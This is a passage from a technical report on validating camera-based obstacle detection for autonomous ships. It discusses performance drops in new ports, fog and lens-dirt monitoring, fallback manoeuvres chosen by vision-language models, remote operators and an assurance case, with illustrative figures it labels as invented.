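Surprisingly, the score for large ships fell most, from 88.4 to 49.6, while the score for small ships fell from 56.7 to 44.6. Of the three datasets, Zhoushan has the highest share of small ships, so many of the small ships in the mixed set probably come from home waters. The team also discarded frames without ships and berthing footage that showed mainly land. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would report a vessel when viewing an empty quay, and such views are a large part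 of what a new port adds.

Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023), in *LaRS*, give a clearer picture of false reports. They trained the same segmentation network on different sets of images and tested each version on the varied lakes, rivers and seas of LaRS:

| Training images | Obstacles found | False reports per obstacle found |
|---|---|---|
| MaSTr1325 (sea only) | 70% | 2.5 |
| MaSTr1478 (the same, plus 153 inland images) | 67% | 0.9 |
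| LaRS training images | 80% | 0.5 |

Training only at sea lowered the share of obstacles the network found by ten percentage points and multiplied its false reports by five. The 153 extra images, many with strong reflections, removed almost two thirds of those false reports but did not help the network find more obstacles. The reduction is encouraging for anyone planning to collect local images, because 153 are about a day's work. A third of LaRS comes from MaSTr1325, and any of those frames that ended up in the test portion inflate the results in the first two rows.

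Outside shipping, *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) compared detectors across many pairs of datasets. Scores dropped most when a detector trained on varied images was tested in one narrow setting, even after the researchers allowed for differences in labels. A port is a narrow setting, so a detector trained on a large and varied set of images still needs a local test.

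Where local images are scarce, developers can generate some. *Neptune-X* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that generates labelled maritime scenes, and reports better detection in settings that the real data covered poorly. Such images can fill gaps in the training data, but they can't show how the detector performs in a port that nobody has filmed.

### Finding an obstacle without naming it

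Segmentation, which labels every pixel as water, sky or obstacle, can handle objects of unknown classes. The ship avoids everything that is not open water, so the network doesn't have to identify a pontoon as long as it doesn't label it as water.

The network must therefore also recognize water, whose appearance changes from port to port too. The 2.5 false reports per obstacle in the table probably arose because the network had been trained only on images of the sea and misclassified reflections on rivers and lakes as solid objects. Stopping for each false report would make it hard for a ship to reach its berth.

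The networks that Žust and colleagues tested did best in frames with fog, wakes or sun glitter, even though wakes and glitter look like obvious causes of failure. The networks did worst in rain, with a dirty lens, or among plants and debris, and strong reflections also reduced their scores substantially. They had trained on similar frames, so the result shows that training can deal with glitter, but not that a network without such training would cope.

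Low objects are harder to detect, and the networks often labelled buoys, swimmers and animals as water. A floating log that shows 20 centimetres above the surface is about 1.5 pixels tall at 245 metres for the 60-degree camera in the earlier examples, and a small wave can hide it. Using earlier frames might help distinguish a log from glitter, because glitter flickers. On LaRS, though, a network that used earlier frames did barely better overall than its single-frame version, and had a clear advantage only at night.

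Some networks segment the picture and name each object, but leave a region blank when their confidence is low. About 24% of their predictions on boats, buoys, swimmers and other floating obstacles were blank. When Žust and colleagues counted every blank as an obstacle, the best of these networks scored within 2.3 points of the best plain segmentation network on a combined measure of precision and recall. Software that ignores blank regions misses real obstacles, so the ship should avoid these regions as it would a boat.

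### Detecting that a picture is unusual

Out-of-distribution detection scores each new picture as a whole, rather than single objects in it, for how much it differs from the training data, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of such differences: faults, such as a camera that produces blurred images; conditions beyond those the designers expected, such as heavier rain; and gaps in the data, often because collecting it would have been too dangerous or expensive. The method can therefore respond to a new port, but also to a dirty lens, which a ship has more direct ways to check for.

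Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, give a maritime example. Software describes each picture in one sentence about whatever matters for navigation, and turns the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It does the same in advance for 1,000 ordinary pictures. The score of a new picture is

score = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any stored vector)

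where cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way. To set the threshold, the team scored each ordinary picture against the other 999 and chose the value that 95% of them stayed below, which was 0.2375.

That choice fixes the false alert rate in advance at about 5%. On 100 new ordinary pictures, the rate was about 4%. The software handles one picture every one or two seconds, so it would raise between 24 and 48 false alerts during the cargo ship's last 20 minutes to its berth. It also flagged all ten pictures that the team had edited to include a hazard, such as a burning dock or floating containers, but a sample that small is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

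If none of the stored pictures shows a container terminal, nearly every picture of one at a new port may trigger an alert, and the operator learns to ignore the alerts. Adding pictures of the terminal to the stored set stops these alerts. But if rowers cross the fairway every evening and appear in the added pictures, they stop triggering alerts too.

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual a picture is rather than how dangerous the scene is. A sailing ship decked out in flags scores high but poses no special risk. A kayak in the ship's path scores low because it is an everyday sight. If fog hides a grey kayak, the sentence describing the picture leaves it out, and the picture passes as one of open water. An alert is therefore a reason to slow down and call someone, but the absence of an alert is no evidence that the way ahead is clear.

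### Letting a vision-language model choose the manoeuvre

After an alert, someone has to work out what the scene means. A blue-and-white flag on a buoy warns of divers below, but software that considers only positions and speeds treats the buoy like any other. The study by Christensen and colleagues mainly tests whether a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, can choose a safe manoeuvre for the ship to follow until a remote operator takes over.

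The software marks the water in the camera picture and draws straight paths ahead of the bow. It discards any path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of anything else, and numbers up to 15 of the rest. The model picks a number and gives a short reason for the operator to read. If it picks zero, the vessel holds position, as it also does if the answer is invalid or never arrives. The operator can override everything with a joystick. This design limits the harm a bad answer can do, although a path may still lead through a swimmer if the segmentation network has labelled them as water.

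The team collected 40 scenes in one sheltered harbour, ten each of diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. An image generator added the fires and signs to real pictures. The team then compared 21 models and settings from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Most models described the fires and signs well. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort got the best average score for understanding the scenes, 0.87 out of 1, but took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. The models failed mainly on small, inconspicuous cues. Of the answers about diver flags, 64% fell in the lowest quarter of all scores, compared with 1% of those about fires. A GPT-5 model graded the answers, so the ranking of the companies is less certain than the difference between flags and fires.

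Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the paths in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it:

| Method | Acceptable path | Among the raters' best paths | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal effort, majority of three answers | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
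| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

The best model chose an acceptable path in 27 of the 40 scenes, compared with 20 for always turning to starboard. With so few scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The team also selected the best model using these same scenes, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. In the fire scenes, following the chosen path for a simulated minute at 1 knot took the vessel 3.5 metres farther from the fire on average, while keeping course took it 4.3 metres closer.

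In the field test, a five-metre research ferry made five runs near a diver flag. The model took about 30 seconds to answer, the ferry followed the chosen path at 1 knot, and an operator ashore took over. The team triggered each alert by hand, so the runs did not test the automatic alert and the manoeuvre together.

The delay matters more on a ship under way than on a ferry that starts from rest. At 6 knots, the cargo ship covers 93 metres in 30 seconds. It should begin to slow as soon as the alert comes, then use the model's answer to decide where to go. The study leaves out glare, rain and night. A model that works from camera pictures also can't help when fog hides the hazard.

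Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and would probably recognise more diver flags, but there appears to be no published repeat of the tests. The closest later work is Lin and Kim's *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026), which cites the fallback study. Their simulated boat receives a description such as "the yellow buoy near the dock" and has to find and approach that object. It succeeded in 97.7% to 98.7% of runs in port layouts that were not in its training. When Lin and Kim removed the step that filters out reflections, piers and other harbour clutter, success in the hardest task fell from 90% to 40%.

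This is good evidence that harbour clutter confuses general-purpose vision models. It is weaker evidence about new ports, because the unfamiliar layouts presumably had the same simulated water and light as the familiar ones. Approaching a buoy on request also does not test how a boat responds to a hazard nobody has mentioned.

### Admitting a new port

The cargo ship's team can start preparing on paper, by checking each line of the design domain against the chart and a year of weather records with a local pilot. They may find that the fairway runs west, so ships arriving in the evening face the low sun, or that a rowing club trains beside the berth. The team also adds the new fairway to the ship's operational envelope and shows the flag state what has changed in the risk assessment.

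Next, the crew takes the ship into the port while the perception system runs and records without steering. The crew notes every craft it sees. A camera on a local tug could collect pictures sooner and at lower cost, but from a different height, and Guo and colleagues list viewpoint among the changes that detectors generalise poorly to.

The team then tests what is different about the port. If the team found an unfamiliar type of fishing boat in the comparison, it hires one and stages approaches with it. Sixty approaches without a miss support a miss rate below 5%. The team can use some days of recordings for retraining but keeps other days for the test. After retraining, the team has to repeat the tests from the first port, because a detector that improves at one port can get worse at another.

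The results determine the ship's highest safe speed. With the 60-second response time and 50-metre margin from the earlier range budget, the ship has to detect a small craft at 307 metres to travel at 6 knots, and at 245 metres to travel at 4 knots. If it detects the local fishing boat at only 200 metres, the highest safe speed is about 2.5 knots. The rudder may not hold the ship in the fairway at that speed, in which case the crew has to keep bringing the ship in themselves.

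The stages might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Stage | Control | Limits | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Crew | Those of a crewed ship | 20 arrivals on at least 10 days |
| Supervised | System, with crew on the bridge | 4 knots, daylight, visibility above 2,000 m | Staged approaches passed; 30 arrivals without the crew having to step in |
| Restricted | System, with a shore operator | The same | 50 arrivals without an unexplained miss |
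| Normal | System, with a shore operator | The full design domain | None |

The team should relax one limit at a time. If it allows night arrivals and speeds of 6 knots in the same week, it can't tell which change caused a new miss. It should also write down the conditions for moving to the next stage and for going back one before the first visit, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep to a schedule.

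### Mooring to unfamiliar bollards

Mooring illustrates the procedure on a smaller task. *Demonstrating a Model-Based Systems Engineering Approach* (2026), from SINTEF Ocean, the university NTNU and Kongsberg Maritime, describes a ship with robotic arms along its sides that place mooring lines on the quay's bollards. The remote operations centre obtains clearance from the port, an onboard controller starts the sequence, cameras find the bollards, and the system decides whether to continue or abort. The paper shows how STPA and test cases can support approval, but it does not report how often the cameras find a bollard.

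Bollards differ in shape, paint and rust, and may have snow or another ship's lines on them. Missing a bollard causes a delay, but detecting one that isn't there is worse, because the arm could put a line over a bin or swing towards a port worker standing where the software predicts a bollard.

The comparison on paper should include the tide. For example, a camera might be 6 metres above the waterline, and the top of the quay 1 metre above high water and 5 metres above low water. From 10 metres away, the camera looks down on the bollards at 27 degrees at high tide but only 6 degrees at low tide, so the same bollard has two very different outlines. If cargo pushes the ship 2 metres deeper, the camera is below the top of the quay at low tide. When the ship is 2 metres from the quay, the edge then hides the lower half of a 50-centimetre bollard that stands half a metre back from it. A detector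 trained at a port with little tide may have had no such view in its training data.

The other steps are easier than for kayaks. Bollards don't move, so the port can survey their positions, and the arm can be programmed to approach only objects within, say, 20 centimetres of a surveyed bollard. Lidar, which Liu and colleagues list as an aid to berthing, can confirm the distance. The arm should stop if anything else is within its reach, whether or not the software can identify it. Evidence also builds up quickly, because a ship that makes 200 calls a year with six lines each attempts 1,200 connections. However, repeated connections to the same few bollards provide less evidence than the same number of connections to different ones.

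The first calls could be restricted to daylight and light wind, with line handlers standing by at a safe distance. The wind limit matters because aborting gets harder as the mooring sequence goes on. The ship can back away before the first line is on, but with one line on it may swing into the quay, so the team has to test aborting at each point in the sequence.

### Port-by-port or general approval

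Approving each port separately fits the evidence best. Detection scores drop by a third or more in mixed waters, and no published method predicts the drop for a particular port. Local tests also reveal things that no general rule would cover, such as a rowing club.

The main objection to approving the system port by port is cost. A ferry operator may be able to afford months of preparation for each of two quays, but the owner of a cargo ship that trades between 40 ports can't, and may not know next month's destinations. A ship may also have to enter an unapproved port in an emergency. Approval can also give false comfort, because ports change. A regatta or a new row of floodlights can make an approved port less familiar to the system than an unapproved one nearby.

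A general approval would have to cover ports the ship has never visited, and each port counts as one test of that claim. If a detector trained on many ports then passes in ten others, it could still fail in up to 26% of all similar ports. Supporting a figure below 5% would take about 60 ports, more than any published maritime dataset is known to have tested separately.

Dividing the approval is sensible for now. Radar, the collision avoidance system and human override depend less on how a port looks, so a flag state can assess them once for all ports. Camera detection of small craft near the quay needs a test in each new port, and a crew or a pilot should bring the ship in until that test has been done. Developers could reduce this work by publishing the results of each port's test, including how the port differed from earlier ones and how far detection dropped. After a few dozen ports, these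 results could be used to check whether the measured differences predict the drop. If they do, a ship could enter a sufficiently similar port after a much shorter test.

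## Detecting degraded sensors and unsafe conditions during a voyage

A ship can pass every test for a port and still arrive there in fog or with salt from spray on its cameras. Under paragraph 8.3.2.2 of IMO's MASS Code, an autonomous system should stay within its operational design domain (ODD) and "be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD". The Code leaves the detection method and its accuracy to the designer.

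*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, distinguishes two tasks that engineers call "monitoring the design domain". One is to compare measured conditions, such as position, speed and weather, with stated limits. The other is to compare the model's input with its training data, as out-of-distribution detection does. The cargo ship can start with measured conditions, because its draft design domain already gives limits in metres, degrees and percentages.

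Even when a ship is within all its operating limits, its camera can miss an object. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), it is an open problem to tell whether a system has left its operating envelope or the envelope was described wrongly. Suppose the camera misses a kayak while the visibility meter reads 1,400 metres, above the required minimum of 1,000. Either the meter is wrong or the minimum is too low. The ship should slow down in both cases, but it also has to save the readings so that someone can later work out which one to correct.

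### What each check misses

| Check | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility meter | Fog density at the ship | A fog bank ahead |
| Contrast of charted marks | Fog along the line to the marks | Fog beyond or beside them; needs daylight and suitable marks |
| Sun position from time and heading | Direct sun near the camera's axis | Cloud cover; sunlight reflected from windows ashore |
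| Painted mark on the foredeck | Dirt on the part of the lens that views the mark | Dirt elsewhere on the lens |
| Horizon | Camera tilt | A camera turned sideways; any error while fog hides the horizon |
| Charted landmarks | A camera turned sideways | Errors smaller than the uncertainty in the ship's position |
| Comparison with radar and AIS | Anything that makes the camera miss vessels | Kayaks that appear on none of the three |

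Salt on the window of a scatter-type visibility meter can also make the air seem clearer than it is, because the salt blocks some of the light the meter measures. The same spray can therefore dirty the camera and disable the fog warning, unless the meter checks its own window for dirt.

Two equally dark charted marks provide another reading. If they stand at distances d₁ and d₂ and have contrasts C₁ and C₂ in the image, then

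β = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

and the visibility is 3/β. With contrasts of 30% at 300 metres and 5% at 900 metres, the visibility is about 1,000 metres. An even film of salt lowers both contrasts by about the same share and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the marks measure the air while the painted mark on the foredeck measures the lens. Ordinary image-quality scores can't replace this calculation. Feng and colleagues explain that such scores don't give a distance, and traffic services need a distance to decide when to restrict traffic or close a channel.

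Neither reading can show a fog bank beyond the farther mark, and marine radar passes through fog without showing it. The ship therefore needs reports from port sensors and other vessels, and it should treat water as unobserved until it has evidence that it could detect something there. A port could provide that evidence by mooring a grey, kayak-sized float at a charted position beside the fairway. If the camera system detects the float at 245 metres or more without using the chart to find it, the ship may continue at 4 knots. This tests detection through the fog, glare and salt present at the time, but only in one direction.

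The sun check should use the planned heading as well as the current one. A ship heading north may have no glare until it turns west into the fairway and the sun is straight ahead.

Alignment checks need clear weather. If the ship's position is uncertain by 5 metres, the bearing to a landmark 300 metres away is uncertain by almost a degree. A single sighting can check the draft limit of 0.1 degrees only if the landmark is nearly 3 kilometres away, which is too far to see in visibility of 1,000 metres. The ship therefore has to check its cameras before it reaches fog and rely on that result afterwards.

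Comparing the camera with radar and AIS can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Suppose the camera normally detects 95% of larger vessels within 800 metres, but has missed three of the last six that radar tracked. If misses were independent, three or more would occur by chance in about one in 450 sets of six. However, in a port with two vessels an hour, six comparisons take three hours.

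### Letting the detection range set the speed

Shyshova, Jiang and Söffker (2025), in *Real-Time Controlled Safety Metric for Use in Autonomous Systems of Safety Relevance*, set a speed limit that changes with the weather. They took data on camera, lidar and radar from published graphs and fitted curves that give the probability of detecting an object at each distance. They combined the three curves and found the distance at which the combined value falls to 90%. The speed limit is the highest speed from which the ship can stop within that distance.

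The study simulates a 110-metre inland cargo vessel on one kilometre of canal:

| Weather | Distance at 90% detection | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 452 m | 6.36 m/s |
| Rain | 270 m | 5.86 m/s |
| Fog | 221 m | 5.14 m/s |

When the simulated fog begins, the vessel travels 83 metres before it slows to the lower speed. If stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the vessel needs roughly 340 metres to stop at the start of that stretch, but its detection range is only 221 metres. Shyshova and colleagues acknowledge the delay and suggest an early weather warning. The delay is a strong reason for a ship entering port to act on the early-warning value instead of waiting until it reaches the limit.

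The formula for combining the sensors is harder to defend. With detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it is

combined value = p₁p₂p₃ / [p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)]

Combining three sensors at 70% each gives 93%, which is too optimistic if the same fog makes all three miss the same objects. Combining a radar at 90%, a lidar at 50% and a camera at 10% gives 50%, although the radar alone detects nine objects in ten, so the combined figure is not the chance that at least one sensor detects the object. A ship would need curves measured with all its sensors running together.

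A 90% threshold also leaves one object in ten undetected at the distance where the ship must start braking. The principle of slowing as detection range shrinks applies well to seagoing ships, but the specific distances don't, because they combine data from other sensors and test conditions, and the scenario doesn't state the fog's visibility in metres.

### Readable rules for an unreliable detector

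Another approach is to learn which conditions go with detection errors, as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* does for a YOLOv5 object detector on road images. The researchers recorded each image's weather, scene, time of day and five measures of image quality, such as brightness and contrast, along with whether the detector had made an error. From 6,127 images, their program formed ten clusters of similar conditions, each with a rule that predicts whether detection will be reliable. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning an image can belong to a cluster to a greater or lesser degree.

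Eight clusters predicted reliable detection and two did not. One of the two represents very dark city streets on clear nights. An engineer can read the rule for such a cluster, look at a typical image and exclude those conditions from the design domain.

The researchers then tested the monitor on separate images within the resulting domain. The figures below are shares of all test images:

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Errors not flagged | False alarms |
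|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy monitor raises few false alarms mainly because it rarely raises alarms at all. It flagged only about 4% of the detector's errors, and in a second test, limited to errors that could cause a crash with a stopped car, it flagged none. A neural network flagged about 85% of those errors but also raised false alarms on 77% of images. These percentages are uncertain because only about a dozen images contained such errors.

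The study concludes that the fuzzy monitor can increase safety with little loss of availability, but its figures support only the claim about availability. The monitor's rule format is the part useful for ships. A maritime version could learn rules from visibility in metres, the sun's angle, wave height and the state of the lens, and a captain could challenge a rule that looked wrong. It would need new data, because the road domain covers clear, cloudy and snowy weather but not fog.

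### When the detector is confident and wrong

A detector's confidence scores are not enough to warn of unsafe conditions, because the detector scores only the objects it reports. When fog hides a kayak, the detector reports nothing, so there is no low score to notice.

The scores for reported objects can also become misleading. Suppose developers have adjusted them in clear weather so that 80% of reports with a score of 0.8 are real. Fog changes the images, so only half of the reports with that score may then be real. The road study describes both wrong detections with high scores and correct ones with low scores.

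*Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a detector could be approved without performing well in every situation if it could recognise when it is uncertain and hand over to a person in time. One way to estimate uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network many times with different random parts switched off and treats wide variation in the outputs as a sign of uncertainty.

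In dense fog, every run may detect nothing in a uniformly grey image. The spread between runs is then small, even though the image doesn't show what lies ahead. Approval based on this spread would need tests in which fog hides the object completely, as well as tests with unusual objects.

Measurements of current conditions can correct some of this false certainty. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines dropout results, training data quality and current readings of fog, light and rain in one Bayesian network, using fault trees to decide which conditions to include. The work is a proof of concept, with a self-parking car as its example.

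An invented example shows why the fog reading matters. Suppose a ship's camera system has an adequate detection range in 97% of all hours but only 60% of foggy ones. Dropout gives low uncertainty 95% of the time when the range is adequate and 80% of the time when it isn't. Without the fog reading, low uncertainty raises the probability of an adequate range to 97.5%. With a reading that shows fog, the probability is only 64%, which gives the ship good reason to slow down.

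The network needs finer categories than those in the parking example, where one fog class covers visibility from 244 to 805 metres. Within that class, an object 245 metres away keeps about 5% of its contrast when visibility is 244 metres and about 40% when it is 805 metres.

A reviewer can also spot mistakes far more easily in a readable rule than in the weights of a neural network. For example, one rule learned in the parking study permits driving in heavier rain when "fog" is at most 2,615 and forbids it above that value. If the number is visibility in metres, as in the paper's table of limits, the rule permits driving in thicker fog and forbids it in clearer air.

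### Missed warnings and needless stops

Every monitor needs a threshold. Take the cargo ship's 200 arrivals a year, with fog beyond the camera's limit on 3% of them. Over ten years, that makes 60 foggy arrivals and 1,940 others. With illustrative error rates, three settings give:

| Setting | Foggy arrivals flagged | False alarm rate | Missed warnings in ten years | False alarms in ten years | Share of alarms that are true |
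|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 10% | 0.6 | 194 | 23% |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 3 | 39 | 60% |
| Strict | 80% | 0.5% | 12 | 10 | 83% |

Suppose the ship moves to a port where such fog occurs on only 0.3% of arrivals. At the medium setting, the monitor works as well as before and still flags 95% of foggy arrivals, but it produces about 6 true alarms and 40 false ones in ten years, so only one alarm in eight is true. Operators who learn this from experience may start to dismiss alarms.

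The right setting depends on what the ship does after an alarm. Compared with the medium setting, the sensitive one avoids 2.4 missed warnings but adds 155 false alarms, or about 65 for each missed warning avoided. If the ship responds by covering the last nautical mile at 4 knots instead of 6, each false alarm delays it by five minutes, for a total of only 13 hours in ten years. If it stops in the fairway instead, 155 needless stops could cause more danger than the extra warnings prevent. The ship can use the sensitive setting for slowing down and require stronger evidence before it stops.

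The alarm also needs separate thresholds for starting and stopping. With a single threshold of 1,000 metres, a visibility reading that hovered around that value would repeatedly switch the alarm on and off. For example, the ship could slow down when the reading drops below 1,200 metres and speed up only after it has stayed above 1,500 metres for ten minutes.

An alarm that clears itself can still indicate a real problem. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes the near-grounding of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* off Norway in 2019. Its generators registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil in one morning, and each cleared within seconds. The engines shut down that afternoon in a storm. Under the Code, there should be as few alerts as practicable, and one alert per situation where possible. If a camera repeatedly loses contrast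 and recovers, a single alert showing the number of repeats would satisfy that principle without hiding the pattern.

### From a degraded state to a fallback state

Once fog puts the camera system outside its design domain, the ship either continues in a degraded state or enters a fallback state. Section 8.4 of the Code calls for predefined, testable procedures for entering and leaving a fallback state. If the risk assessment shows a need for it, the ship should always have at least two fallback states to choose from, each independent of the other. In a narrow channel, each of the usual responses has a weakness.

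Slowing down gives the ship more time but makes it harder to steer. In a cross-current of 1 knot, a ship making 6 knots through the water has to point about 10 degrees into the current to stay on its line, and at 4 knots about 14 degrees. In this current, a ship 100 metres long and 15 metres wide takes up 31 metres of the fairway's width at 6 knots, 40 metres at 4 knots and 63 metres at 2 knots.

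**Relying on radar** works for larger vessels, but still depends on the port or another sensor to close the gap for kayaks.

**Sounding fog signals** warns people the ship hasn't detected. Rule 35 of the collision regulations requires a power-driven vessel moving through the water to sound one prolonged blast at least every two minutes. That interval is too long for a nearby kayak, because a ship at 4 knots and a kayak approaching it get 390 metres closer in two minutes. A signal every 30 seconds would be safer. The rule also applies near areas of restricted visibility, so a ship should start sounding before it enters a fog bank. The ship also needs microphones, because it must respond to other vessels' signals.

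**Holding position** requires thrusters strong enough for the wind and current. Without them, a stopped ship in a 1-knot cross-current drifts 40 metres in 78 seconds, which may be enough to put it aground. A ship that is under way but stopped must sound two prolonged blasts instead of one, so the signal must match its actual movement.

**Anchoring** needs space because the 100-metre ship, with 50 metres of chain out, can swing through a circle about 300 metres across and block the channel. Under Rule 9, vessels must avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow. Under the Code, anchoring equipment should still work autonomously or remotely in a fallback state, which is sensible for a ship that has lost power and is drifting towards rocks.

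An automatic safety response can create a greater danger than the one it prevents, as happened on the *Viking Sky*. The ship's control system shut down the engines to protect them from damage, apparently without any input from the crew. The ship had 1,373 people on board, the anchors didn't hold, and by Porathe's account it came within ten minutes and a ship's length of grounding. He argues that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown. A rule that stops a ship whenever its camera becomes unreliable could also put the ship in greater danger.

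The cargo ship's best fallback depends on where it is. Before it passes the outer buoy, it can wait in an anchorage. Once it has entered the narrow fairway, continuing slowly on radar to the nearest safe berth may be less dangerous than stopping, provided the port holds back other traffic and a tug stands by. The plan should therefore name a last safe waiting point and require a new check of fog, lenses and traffic there. If the ship later can't enter any fallback state, the Code provides for an alert, and a contingency plan has to take effect.

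### A remote operator behind the same camera

The other common response is to hand control to an operator ashore. Porathe asks whether an operator needs six seconds or six minutes to understand the situation, and concludes that it depends on how closely the operator has been following the ship. At 6 knots, the cargo ship covers 19 metres in six seconds and 1.1 kilometres in six minutes. Christensen and colleagues call the time between alert and intervention the handover window, during which the vessel must remain safe by itself. Under the Code, the operator should likewise have "ample time" and enough information to take over.

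Porathe proposes a display with only the most urgent information: what has happened, what the ship will do next, how long remains before it acts, and whether visibility is so poor that Rule 19 applies. He also insists that automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. His paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much time the display would save.

Even with a good display, an operator can't see a kayak that the camera hasn't recorded. The operator sees the same foggy image as the detector, often after compression has removed some faint contrast. A person may recognise a vague shape that the software rejects, so the operator may still help. A team could measure this benefit by replaying footage of foggy approaches that include a satellite-tracked dummy kayak and counting how many of the detector's misses an operator finds in time. Until someone has done that, the safety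 argument shouldn't count the operator as an independent layer of protection against fog.

The benefit of information from outside the ship is clearer, because the operator can look at a port camera on the other side of the fog bank, call the traffic service or ask a nearby pilot what is in the fairway. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project took this wider view when it studied how operators ashore could detect and diagnose a ship's hazardous deviations from its planned route in time to act. The team defined a design domain for monitoring ships near the coast, tested it in simulators and real conditions, and ran shadow trials with maritime practitioners.

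The project's summary gives no detection rates or response times, so it doesn't show that remote operators make a ship safer in fog. Its three remaining concerns are more informative:

- Operators could take the blame for accidents over which they had no meaningful influence.
- Researchers still need ways for people to support the ship's reasoning without taking full control.
- Operators need a dependable way to use information from untrusted sources, such as the public.

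The first concern applies to the foggy camera. An operator who receives a grey image ten seconds before a collision has formal control but almost no chance of preventing the collision. The other two concerns suggest more useful roles. If a member of the public reports rowers in the fairway, the operator could lower the ship's speed limit without taking over the steering. A false report would delay the ship by a few minutes.

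Fog can also affect several ships at once. Porathe describes an earlier project in which one operator would monitor six vessels on the open ocean. If each vessel needed help 3% of the time for unrelated reasons, two or more would need it together only about 1.2% of the time. But if one fog bank covers all six, they can all need help at once. IMO expects operators to be able to pass alerts to another workstation, but that helps only if the other workstation is staffed. A control centre therefore has to plan its staffing for foggy days, when Murray and colleagues' advice to minimise calls to shore matters most.

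### Cleaning, calibration and maintenance

Dirty lenses are one of the few problems in this section that a ship can fix during the voyage. Most published work on detecting them is about cars. *SoilingNet* (2019) says a dirt detector can start a cleaning system, lower confidence in the affected part of the image or switch off software that depends on it. Locating the dirt helps because the rest of the image may still be usable. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) adds that mud can block a camera completely, and mentions water sprays and ultrasonic cleaners as remedies. Salt is harder to notice than mud because it forms a thin film, so a ship would need its own training images or direct measurements of contrast.

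The cleaning system in *SoildNet* (2019) sprays warm water from a tank that someone has to refill. On an uncrewed ship, an empty or frozen tank disables cleaning, but this doesn't affect the camera until the next spray is due. The ship should report the water level before departure, clean one camera at a time, and check the painted mark after each wash. If the mark's contrast stays low, either salt remains or the lens is scratched.

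Calibration can hide faults as well as correct them. If a technician records the "clean" reference while a film of salt is still on the lens, every later reading looks better than it should. The painted mark also fades, which makes a clean lens look dirty. A reliable reference needs a freshly cleaned lens, a mark in known condition and similar light for each comparison. After anyone replaces a camera or its bracket, the team should repeat the alignment check in clear weather before the ship relies on that camera again.

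Chapter 15 of the Code covers maintenance. Crews should be able to isolate a system safely before work and restart it safely afterwards. Qualified people, on board or ashore, should have access to the manuals, monitor faults, verify their causes and arrange corrections. While a camera is off, safe isolation means that the perception system must mark the camera's view as unobserved.

The chapter gives no interval for cleaning or calibration, so the submitter has to justify one. If salt removes 1.5 percentage points of contrast a day, contrast falls to the draft warning level of 90% after about a week and to the 80% limit after 13 days. One rough crossing could cause the same loss in an hour, so a fixed weekly wash is inadequate by itself. If automatic washing fails, a person ashore can diagnose the problem but can't wipe the lens, so the ship has to continue without that camera or wait for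 someone to come aboard.

The maintenance records should be kept for longer than the Code's 30-day minimum for stored data. A bracket that sags by 0.01 degrees a month reaches the draft alignment limit in ten months, but no single month's record would show much change.

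## Judging the assurance case and keeping it valid

An assessor from the flag state or a classification society has to decide whether the design documents, test results and monitoring plans form a convincing argument. The assessor usually wasn't at the trials and can't repeat them, so a good assurance case makes its weak points easy to find.

It starts with a precise claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends naming the versions of the system and model, the operating domain and the acceptable risk. For the cargo ship, the claim might read:

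The ship keeps 200 metres away from vessels over 10 metres long and collides with a smaller craft at most once in 1,000 years. This holds when it runs perception software 4.2 in the charted fairway of its home port, by day, at no more than 4 knots and in visibility of at least 500 metres (5% threshold).

### A compact case for the fog claim

The figures below are invented, and some come from the earlier examples.

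| Sub-claim | Evidence | Open assumption | Who guarantees it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects vessels over 10 m at 820 m or more | Type approval; 320 encounters in fog without a miss | Other vessels do at most 8 knots | Port traffic service | Good |
| The ship gets clear in time without leaving the fairway | Simulations with late and missing detections; 30 supervised arrivals | Real radar errors resemble the simulated ones | Radar maker | Fair |
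| The ship recognises fog thicker than its limit | One winter of readings from ship and port sensors | No fog bank lies between the sensors | Nobody | Weak |
| Small craft stay out of the fairway in fog | Port rule and patrol log | People obey, and have time to get ashore | Port | Weakest |
| The ship detects small craft that are there anyway | 60 staged approaches in fog, 9 missed | The tests resemble the fog and craft on the route | Developer | Weak |
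| If it can't continue, the ship reaches a safe waiting place | Three drills in clear weather | A berth and a tug are free | Port | Weak |

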